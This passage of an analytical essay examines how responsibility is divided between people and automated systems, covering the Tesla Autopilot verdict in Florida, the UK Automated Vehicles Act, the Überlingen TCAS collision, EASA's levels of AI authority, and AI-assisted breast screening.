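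In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding and feeling around for a phone, and by pressing the accelerator he was overriding the features that might have helped him. Tesla said it had repeatedly warned him to pay attention and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It said the victims' experts could not name one with all the features they wanted and had conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. It added that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

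Tesla added that almost any safety feature, even a seat belt, may encourage a few reckless drivers while protecting everyone else. If manufacturers have to pay for the harm those drivers cause, they may stop offering the feature. The Chamber of Commerce gave the example of a car that brakes for objects outside its lane. Such a car will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

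Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both, the jury must consider the state of technology at the time of manufacture, which favours Tesla on the emergency brakes. Foreseeability favours the plaintiffs, because inattention is a foreseeable way to use Autopilot and Tesla had records of it in McGee's case.

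Tesla could have suspended drivers for longer after repeated strikeouts without adding a new sensor. Cummings thought the changes in a later Tesla recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot that day. He could still have dropped his phone while driving by hand, but a driver who has to steer has an obvious reason not to look at the floor for long. It therefore seems reasonable to give Tesla some of the blame.

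### From the total loss to Tesla's share

In August 2025, after a three-week trial and less than a day of deliberation, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Under this approach, called comparative fault, the jury decides how much the victims lost and what percentage of the fault belongs to each party. In this case, Tesla had to pay only its own percentage of the loss.

Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the total loss as $129 million. Tesla's motion gives Angulo's part as $70 million, which leaves $59 million for the Benavides estate's claim. The table shows the division in millions of dollars.

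| | Total loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | 59.00 | 39.53 | 19.47 |
| Angulo | 70.00 | 46.90 | 23.10 |
| Total | 129.00 | 86.43 | 42.57 |

Tesla's figures match the exact awards given in the news report *Benavides v. Tesla*. McGee was not a defendant in this trial because he had already settled with the victims, and the amount of his settlement with the Benavides family is confidential. The $86.43 million therefore reflects the share of blame assigned to him, and the victims may have received much less from him.

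The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. That brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, more than four-fifths of which did not depend on its 33% share of fault.

Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September 2026 the victims' side argued there that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw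 out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the 33%. Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct comparable to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group that supports Tesla, points out that a Florida appeals court rejected them in 2025 in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. Tesla has also argued for several smaller reductions. The next table shows what it would pay under each, in millions of dollars.

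| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
| No punitive damages, and a total loss of $69 million | 22.77 | 0 | 22.77 |

The second row depends on which amount is tripled to set Florida's three-to-one cap. Tesla triples only its own share of the loss. Tripling the full $129 million would set the cap at $387 million, which would not reduce the award.

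### What other manufacturers can learn from the verdict

A jury can consider details that no legislator would think of, such as McGee's 23 strikeouts. But it doesn't have to explain its percentages, so the verdict is a poor substitute for a technical standard. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* infers that the jurors accepted the arguments about restricting Autopilot to suitable roads and keeping drivers attentive. Even if they did, another manufacturer can't tell from "33%" whether a better camera would have been enough or geofencing would also have been needed.

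Other juries may also disagree. Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California, and most similar cases never reached a jury. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla could have settled the Key Largo case for $60 million but refused. Since the verdict, it has settled at least four other cases, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Those settlements may compensate victims and make Tesla more careful, but they don't give anyone else a rule to follow.

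A manufacturer's liability also depends on whether the victim was the driver or a bystander. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but according to the Marquette article, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from the manufacturer. If McGee had hit a tree and been the only person hurt, Tesla would have owed him nothing in those states, even with the same design and the same division of fault. Comparative fault therefore gives manufacturers a much weaker reason to protect inattentive drivers than to protect the people they might hit.

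### When the prosecutor has to choose

Criminal courts can't divide guilt for an offence by percentage. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car had failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and its safety driver was streaming a television show instead of watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

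Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, treats this as a case of vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice problems when they passively monitor something that usually works. Htin argues that the driver became a "liability sponge" for the design's failures, an idea similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. Vigilance decrement explains why a safety driver might get bored, and why Uber should have expected it. It does less to excuse a driver for watching a television show when the job was to monitor the road. The criminal case dealt with the driver's fault and left the company's to a private settlement.

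### How the British Act divides responsibility

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would settle in advance who is responsible for the driving at each moment of a journey. A vehicle qualifies only if it passes the "self-driving test", which requires that it be designed to travel autonomously and able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A vehicle can pass for some places and conditions and fail for others, so a car might qualify for motorways in dry weather but not for city streets.

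The Secretary of State then decides whether to authorise the vehicle. Before authorising any vehicle, the minister must put before Parliament a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation must name the self-driving feature and specify how it turns on and off, where and when it may operate, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control.

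Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which would often be the manufacturer. This company is named in a public register and has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the Secretary of State may change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement.

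The user-in-charge is a person who sits where they could drive the car but isn't driving it. While the self-driving feature is on, they commit no offence through the way the car drives, such as when it speeds or runs a red light. Parliament limited this immunity to the manner of driving, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can still commit an offence. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to use the feature where it isn't authorised, or leave the car parked illegally.

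Some features will need to hand control back, for example when a car is about to leave the motorway. The car does this with a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take over. The Secretary of State must impose requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- every lawful user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled people
- the period is long enough for them to prepare and take control
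- the car continues to drive itself safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another signal when the period ends
- the car deals safely with the situation if nobody has taken over

The immunity ends when the transition period does, even if the user-in-charge has not taken over. But it still applies if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the missed handover. Someone who takes over in time does not commit an offence because of something the car did earlier, provided they have since driven as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

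| Stage of the journey | Can the person commit an offence through the manner of driving? |
|---|---|
| The person is driving | Yes |
| The self-driving feature is on | No |
| The car has demanded a handover and the period is running | No |
| The period has ended and nobody has taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the missed handover |
| The person has taken over | Yes, but not for the results of what the car did earlier if they have since driven carefully and competently |

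In court, the person would have to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that the transition period had not expired. If they claim that the car failed to deal safely with a missed handover, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A driver would need the car's records to support much of this. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share information, but it will depend on the detailed rules whether an accused driver could easily get it.

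According to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, a vehicle that needs no user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi, must have a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This puts a company in a position like that of the hospital or bank, because it can compare many vehicles and could lose its licence. The operator's staff may still have to monitor screens for long periods, so the monitoring problem could move from the car to a control room.

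The immunity covers only criminal offences, so it can't be compared directly with the Florida verdict. An older British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. The insurer of an automated vehicle pays people injured while the vehicle was driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Victims don't have to wait for a jury to divide the fault before they are paid. The 2018 Act is already in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026).

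### What is in force in late 2026

The central parts of the 2024 Act don't yet apply. The government's online copy, current to June 2026, marks the rules on authorisation, self-driving entities and operator licences as prospective. The immunity depends on these rules, because nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government has authorised a vehicle.

The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. The government closed its consultation on the detailed framework in March 2026. It had originally planned to have the whole system running in 2026, but an encyclopaedia article, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, gives late 2027 as the new date.

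Marketing restrictions will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* explains that they are meant to distinguish self-driving systems from driver assistance that always needs a human in charge. They address part of the Florida victims' complaint, since a misleading description could make a driver think the car needs less supervision than it does. But McGee knew his car wasn't self-driving and still expected it to save him, so a more accurate name might not have changed what he did.

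### The Key Largo crash under British rules

The Act would not have protected McGee even if he had crashed in Britain with the whole Act in force. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road and be ready to intervene. The Act's definition of autonomous travel excludes driving that needs this supervision. The car therefore couldn't have been authorised, McGee couldn't have been a user-in-charge, and Tesla wouldn't have had the duties of a self-driving entity. McGee would have been an ordinary driver who ran a stop sign, and the victims would have needed ordinary negligence and product liability law to recover anything from Tesla.

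The Uber test car would have fallen outside the Act for the same reason, because Uber had put someone in it to monitor the road. The Act would therefore have covered neither death, although Parliament wrote it partly to decide who is responsible when a car drives itself.

This exclusion is sensible, because if drivers of Level 2 cars had immunity, they would have less reason to supervise systems that need supervision. But it also lets a manufacturer avoid the duties of a self-driving entity by describing its system as driver assistance, which leaves its customers responsible for the driving. As the system improves, customers will feel less need to watch it, and what they do will fall further short of what the law requires.

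If McGee's car had been authorised to drive itself on Card Sound Road, he would probably have lost his immunity by pressing the accelerator, because someone who is controlling the vehicle's motion does not count as a user-in-charge. The Act would at least have made this easier to establish, since a British authorisation must specify how the driver turns the feature on and off. In Florida the two sides argued over which functions still worked while his foot was on the pedal.

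If the driver had kept his foot off the pedal and the car had run the stop sign by itself, he would not have committed an offence through the way the car was driven, even if he was looking for his phone. The self-driving entity would have had to explain the failure to the regulator and might have lost its authorisation. The jury divided responsibility for the crash by percentage, whereas the Act assigns responsibility for the driving mostly according to who or what was in control at the time. The Act's approach is more predictable but doesn't reflect a mixture of causes as well.

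### Whether people can take back control

The Act avoids the worst of the monitoring problem. Htin argues that human brains are suited to active engagement, not long periods of supervision, and that operators are least able to react at the moment a normally reliable system fails. A user-in-charge only has to respond to a signal, which is much easier than noticing that something is wrong when no alarm has sounded. McGee faced the harder task at Key Largo, where the car detected the obstacles but gave no audible warning.

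Responding well is still difficult. Someone who has been reading for an hour must put down the book, work out where the other vehicles are and decide what to do. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 300 metres in ten seconds. The person is also likely to have to take over when conditions are difficult, so they may get little practice in easier ones. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths without their AI after only three months of using it, and drivers who rarely drive might also get worse at driving.

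A cautious manufacturer might make the car signal for a handover whenever there is slight doubt. People who repeatedly take over for no apparent reason may start to respond slowly, as with the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. But if the car rarely signals for a handover, its user may forget what the signal means.

The requirement to deal safely with a missed handover is therefore the most important protection in the Act, because it obliges the manufacturer to plan for users who fail to respond. If the car ignored a stop sign after its user failed to take over, it would be hard to argue that it had dealt safely with the situation, and the user would probably keep their immunity. The case is harder if the car stops in a traffic lane because nobody took over. Stopping might be the safest thing it could do, but the user could then be prosecuted for an obstruction that the car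 created.

None of this helps if the car doesn't detect that something is wrong, because it then makes no transition demand and the user-in-charge has no duty to notice the danger. The law is fair to that person, but other road users lose the protection of a driver who might have looked up. Whether they are safer overall depends on how often the car fails without warning, which the regulator would have to judge before authorising it.

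The Act also does not fix the length of the transition period, requiring only that it be "long enough" for the user to prepare and take control. Someone absorbed in a film will need longer than someone glancing at a map. If the detailed rules base the period on an alert driver in a test, many real users will miss the deadline and lose their immunity. Regulators could reduce that risk by testing handovers with people who have been doing something else for an hour, and by setting the period to suit the slower ones.

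## Aviation: who prevails when pilot, controller and machine disagree

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act establishes before a journey who will be responsible for the driving. Aviation has an older rule of this kind for pilots who receive opposite instructions from an air traffic controller and a cockpit computer. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, approved clear wording for this rule, effective from 2003. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the computer.

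That computer ran conventional software. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is now writing rules for AI systems that will advise pilots and controllers or take over some of their tasks, and it is harder to predict how such systems will fail.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, he was working alone and had to keep walking between two radar screens ten feet apart to handle an unexpected late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and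 phoned Zurich three times but got no answer.

Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). Fifty seconds before the collision, it warned both crews of nearby traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly, and their commander ordered the descent. With 36 seconds left, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend.

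The Boeing's crew followed the system's advice to descend. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out the system's "climb" advisory, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody had told the controller about the system's advice. The controller repeated the instruction to descend and then reported the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

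Each crew followed its airline's training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual followed American guidance, under which pilots respond to TCAS first and then inform the controller. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could be read as meaning that the controller had priority.

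By law, Germany's accident investigators look for ways to prevent future accidents and don't assign blame. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) still lists the Tupolev crew's descent against the system's advice as an immediate cause, along with the controller's late instruction. It also cites contradictory international rules and managers in Zurich who had for years tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested. The investigators could recommend a remedy for each cause, whereas a jury dividing fault by percentage, as in the Key Largo case, would have had to weigh the causes against one another.

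### Why following different rules was worse than following either one

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each one will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when less than 48 seconds remain. Pilots are then meant to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but not yet do so. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The designers assumed that pilots would do so by hand, at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking the controller.

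The computers on the two aircraft exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Engineers programmed the thresholds and logic. The system isn't machine learning, because it learns nothing from data. EASA's AI guidance excludes rule-based software that the agency has already certified.

The advice works only if crews follow it. At Überlingen, the controller had told the Tupolev to descend and had not told the Boeing to change altitude. Each crew could follow either the controller or the advice, which gives four combinations.

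| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend | They move apart |
| Controller: descend | Controller: stay level | The Tupolev passes below |
| TCAS: climb | Controller: stay level | The Tupolev passes above |
| Controller: descend | TCAS: descend | Both descend |

Only the last combination keeps the aircraft at about the same height, and that is what happened. If both crews had followed the controller, the aircraft would probably have missed each other, though the instruction came too late to guarantee the prescribed distance. Neither crew could know which rule the other was following. Having all crews follow the same rule therefore matters even more than which of the two rules they follow.

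There are still good reasons to prefer TCAS. It always sends the two aircraft in opposite directions, and it works even if the controller is distracted or the telephones are down. FlightGlobal adds that a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

TCAS can also reverse an advisory that isn't working. At Überlingen it instead strengthened both advisories, instructing the Boeing's crew to descend faster and, 14 seconds later, the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. A later version of the software addressed problems with reversals, according to *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA.

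### The priority rule

ICAO had already told states in 1997, in an attachment on pilot training, that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the resolution advisory. But other documents were less clear, and airlines trained their crews differently.

In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its pilots obeyed, even though their TCAS told them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, on the advice of its own TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's last-second dive seriously injured nine people. Japan's investigators sent their recommendations to ICAO a few weeks after Überlingen, and in October 2002 the BFU recommended giving resolution advisories priority over the controller's instructions.

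Under the procedures ICAO adopted, pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even if the controller has told them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same rule as binding law in Britain, which took it from a European regulation.

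Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. The rule works only if the pilot has time to report. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported its manoeuvre 13 seconds before the collision, while the controller was busy at another screen. The Tupolev's crew acknowledged the controller's instruction to descend without mentioning their TCAS advisory to climb. The BFU later recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically.

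The rule deliberately leaves pilots little room for judgment. A pilot who follows it will hardly ever replace a correct advisory with a wrong manoeuvre, but will also seldom catch a wrong advisory. This trade-off is worthwhile if the system is rarely wrong and the pilot has only seconds to check it. IFALPA tells pilots to follow an advisory even if they think they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one.

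The reasoning for giving TCAS priority doesn't automatically extend to AI. TCAS does one narrow task, and engineers can trace each advisory to the logic they wrote. If regulators gave the same priority to a less predictable system, pilots would have to follow its mistaken instructions too.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies an AI system by its authority, meaning what it can decide without a person's approval. The main source is Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper builds on a 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues that separates four kinds of work a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out.

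In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) defines **Level 0** as automation that gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. Software that labels old flight recordings for an archive might qualify.

**Level 1A** (augmentation) systems help a person acquire or analyse information, for example by predicting where nearby aircraft will be in five minutes. **Level 1B** (assistance) systems help the person choose what to do. EASA's example is a system that suggests a radio frequency, which the user accepts or changes.

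**Level 2A**, cooperation, covers systems that act automatically under the user's direction. For example, an AI might continue an automatic landing at the height where the pilot must either land or abandon the approach, but the pilot can still go around. The division of tasks is fixed beforehand, and the user can check every decision and stop every action.

**Level 2B**, collaboration, allows the AI to make some decisions relatively independently, and the human and the AI can reassign tasks as they go. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks to the one human pilot of an aircraft with a reduced crew.

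At **Level 3A**, the AI decides and acts, and a person steps in only when an alert shows that safety requires it. For example, an operator supervising a fleet of drones might end one drone's flight after an alert. At **Level 3B**, there is no user to step in, as would be the case for a delivery drone that flies with nobody watching.

| Level | Who decides | Who may override | Who remains responsible |
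|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No decision involved | Not applicable | No decision to answer for |
| 1A and 1B | The user | The user, who can ignore the output | The user, as now |
| 2A | The user, or the AI under the user's direction | The user, for every decision and action | The user, as now |
| 2B | The user and the AI, partly independently | The user, who can intervene in every action | The user, as now |
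| 3A | The AI | The user, after an alert and only for safety | Not settled |
| 3B | The AI | Nobody | Not settled |

Issue 02 treats accountability as unchanged from current practice for Levels 1 and 2. For Level 3, it says future guidance must consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability. EASA's conference paper two years later still said that regulators should ask who remains responsible under advanced automation.

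A system with several functions gets the highest level that any of them reaches, and keeps it throughout the flight. If in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher level. These rules prevent a company from describing a powerful system by its most harmless function. But the level doesn't show who is in charge of a particular decision, which Baum and Laux think is the better question.

The levels also don't show how free the user is in practice. An AI that told pilots to climb or descend and left the flying to them, as TCAS does, would be Level 1B, where the user has "full" authority. But if the priority rule applied to it, the pilot would have almost no choice. EASA also keeps a system at Level 1B if it shows the user only some of the possible options, so a pilot may never learn that the AI left out the best one.

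### Responsibility at Level 2B

EASA's Level 2B is the hardest case for the rule that the user remains responsible. In EASA's example, the AI controls the speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and doesn't interfere with the throttles. EASA allows either the AI or the pilot to hold a task, but not both at once.

Assigning each task to either the pilot or the AI makes it clear who is doing what, which was unclear at Überlingen, but it also leaves only one of them working on each task. If the AI lets the aircraft get too slow, the pilot has to notice while doing a different task. The pilot can intervene at any time, so on paper has enough control to be responsible. A driver watching a car's automatic steering is in much the same position.

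The main argument for EASA's approach is that captains already answer for work they delegate. A captain can't watch everything a co-pilot does, yet few people think it unfair to hold the captain responsible. But unlike software, a human co-pilot has a licence and can share the blame. If EASA keeps the present arrangement, captains may get more of the blame than their control justifies.

### The 2025 notice

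EASA has begun to turn its concept papers, which are guidance, into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, and should maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI.

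Unmanned Airspace also lists human factors among the notice's subjects. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 02, so Issue 02 is a good guide to what EASA wants on explanations, shared situational awareness and the division of tasks.

Under Issue 02, an explanation must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail at the right time. A developer might want to know how a model weighs its inputs, but a pilot on final approach needs something much shorter. The experiments on doctors give little reason to expect that explanations alone will help pilots catch errors.

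Shared awareness means that the person and the AI work from the same picture of what is happening. EASA acknowledges that an AI system has only a "representation" of the situation, and says it uses the word "awareness" for ease of reading. Issue 02 requires shared awareness for collaboration at Level 2B, but not for cooperation at Level 2A, where the system follows a fixed division of tasks and reports back to the user.

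EASA advises applicants to document the task allocation for each operating scenario, including those in which the AI isn't working as expected. Those scenarios also matter for error management, because someone has to detect the failure and recover from it. In its 2026 paper, EASA describes a workable human role as one that includes training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and accepts that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough by itself.

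EASA has also moved over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its human-factors guidance, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by its representative Waller. This seems right, because over-reliance depends on workload, alerts and practice as much as on attitude. The slides list loss of skill as a separate risk.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says it doesn't permit AI that keeps learning during certified operations. Developers have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. EASA also limits how critical the AI's function can be. Under Issue 02, it will initially reject supervised-learning systems whose AI components need either of the two strictest assurance levels for airborne equipment, which generally apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic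 or hazardous. The limits for unsupervised learning are tighter.

These exclusions probably do more for safety at present than the human-factors provisions. They keep the AI out of the functions where a missed mistake would be worst, so safety there doesn't depend on a pilot noticing the AI's mistakes.

### Where the rules stand

The notice, which was open to public consultation for three months, is still a proposal. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. Much of the practical detail depends on that second notice, because the terms of reference list 17 regulations or sets of rules on subjects from airworthiness to controllers' licences. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference discusses the first notice but doesn't mention the second.

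EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge). EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It is draft guidance and doesn't permit anyone to operate a Level 3 system.

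Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system until 2050. If he is right, Level 1 systems, in which the user makes every decision, will be the main concern for years.

### When a check counts as independent

Aviation organisations also use AI tools on the ground, for example to help inspect aircraft for damage. They may have to "qualify" such a tool, which means producing evidence that it is reliable enough for its purpose. In its 2026 paper, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

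The principle makes sense because an unreliable tool does little harm if a sound check catches its errors, and a small maintenance firm could try a tool without paying for a full technical assessment. But automation bias makes it hard for a person to check the tool's output both fully and independently.

Suppose an AI examines photographs of 10,000 aircraft panels, 100 of which are cracked, and fails to flag ten of the cracked panels. An engineer who looks only at the flagged panels will miss all ten, however carefully they look, so this isn't a full check.

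If the engineer looks at all 10,000 panels but can see the AI's flags, the check may not be independent. Skitka's students missed about 41% of the events their aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid. If engineers did the same, they would miss about four of the ten cracks with the flags visible, and most likely none without them. Engineers are trained for this work and the students weren't, so the real difference might be much smaller. But a crack that is hard for the AI to see may also be hard for the engineer to see.

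It would be safer for the engineer to inspect every panel and record the results before seeing the AI's. The AI would then save no labour, though it could still find cracks the engineer missed, which may be worth paying for. But an organisation that bought it to save time will be tempted to shorten the inspection and still call it independent.

The problem is smaller when an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, an AI might draw up a maintenance schedule for 200 aircraft, and a simple conventional program could then check that every aircraft meets its inspection deadlines. The result of that check doesn't depend on how convincing the schedule looks. EASA's exemption suits this kind of tool best.

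EASA's paper gives no test for whether a human check is independent. An organisation could run a seeded-error test, adding photographs of known cracks with the AI's flags removed and counting how many the engineer finds. If it couldn't show a high catch rate, it would have to qualify the tool. An inspector could then measure whether the AI's output was "independently verified", a phrase that now only describes the procedure.

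### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, wants a stricter limit than EASA's. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 2B gives AI such authority. According to de Vos's *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (2026), the association and IFALPA argue in a joint paper that AI should offer options instead of directives, and that pilots must always be able to override it. They also consider AI incompatible with civil aviation if nobody can examine its reasoning.

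EASA answers that stronger requirements should accompany greater authority. It told Halldale that its framework lets low-risk uses advance faster while requiring more safeguards and oversight for the most critical ones. It also points to the limits on criticality and learning. Its 2026 paper adds that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit that conventional methods couldn't provide, so refusing them would mean losing that benefit.

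The pilots' demand for options is too broad as a general principle. A resolution advisory is a directive, and IFALPA tells pilots always to follow one. At Überlingen, discussion in the Tupolev's cockpit used up part of the 36 seconds available. If a future AI proved as dependable as TCAS at an equally urgent task, presenting its advice as an option could bring back the danger that the priority rule removed. The federation's two positions are compatible if its objection is to systems not yet shown to be this dependable.

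The joint paper's argument about responsibility is stronger. It holds that people who answer for an outcome need to understand the system and have matching control over it. EASA accepts this in part, since it keeps the user able to intervene throughout Level 2. But this ability is of little use to a pilot who has no reason to suspect a problem. EASA could ask an applicant to show, in a simulator, how often ordinary pilots notice the AI's failures in time. If they seldom do, it would be sensible to change the system or move responsibility for those failures to the company that designed it.

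Such measurements raise another dispute, over data. Pilots accept flight monitoring on condition that airlines keep the data confidential and use it only for safety. The two organisations oppose using it for discipline or performance surveillance without collective consent. They are especially wary of eye-tracking, which could show whether a pilot looked at an instrument before accepting the AI's advice. EASA wants AI systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation. A record of how often each pilot catches the AI's errors would help an airline find a badly designed alert, but the airline could also use it to blame individual pilots.

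## Breast screening: dividing the reading between radiologists and AI

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is the kind of independent check that EASA has in mind for some AI tools. Researchers have now let AI do part of this reading for several hundred thousand women. These studies counted real cancers, whereas most of the experiments with doctors and cadets used planted errors. One study also followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed.

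### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend two readers so that screening misses fewer cancers. In Germany, two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Britain, a third expert settles disagreements, a process called arbitration. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* notes that the second British reader may or may not know what the first decided.

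That knowledge can undo much of the benefit. Suppose each radiologist misses 20% of the visible cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the pair will miss only 4%, but if the second always agrees with the first, the pair will miss 20%. Real pairs are somewhere in between, since a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see.

Double reading takes a lot of labour. Radiologists may read hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, and many countries have too few radiologists. Double reading also misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. A programme might therefore want AI to save labour or to find more cancers, but an arrangement that achieves one goal could easily hinder the other.

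### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) aimed at both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either standard double reading or screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system.

The AI system Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that the radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks, then looked again with suspicious areas marked. The radiologists, not the AI, decided whom to recall.

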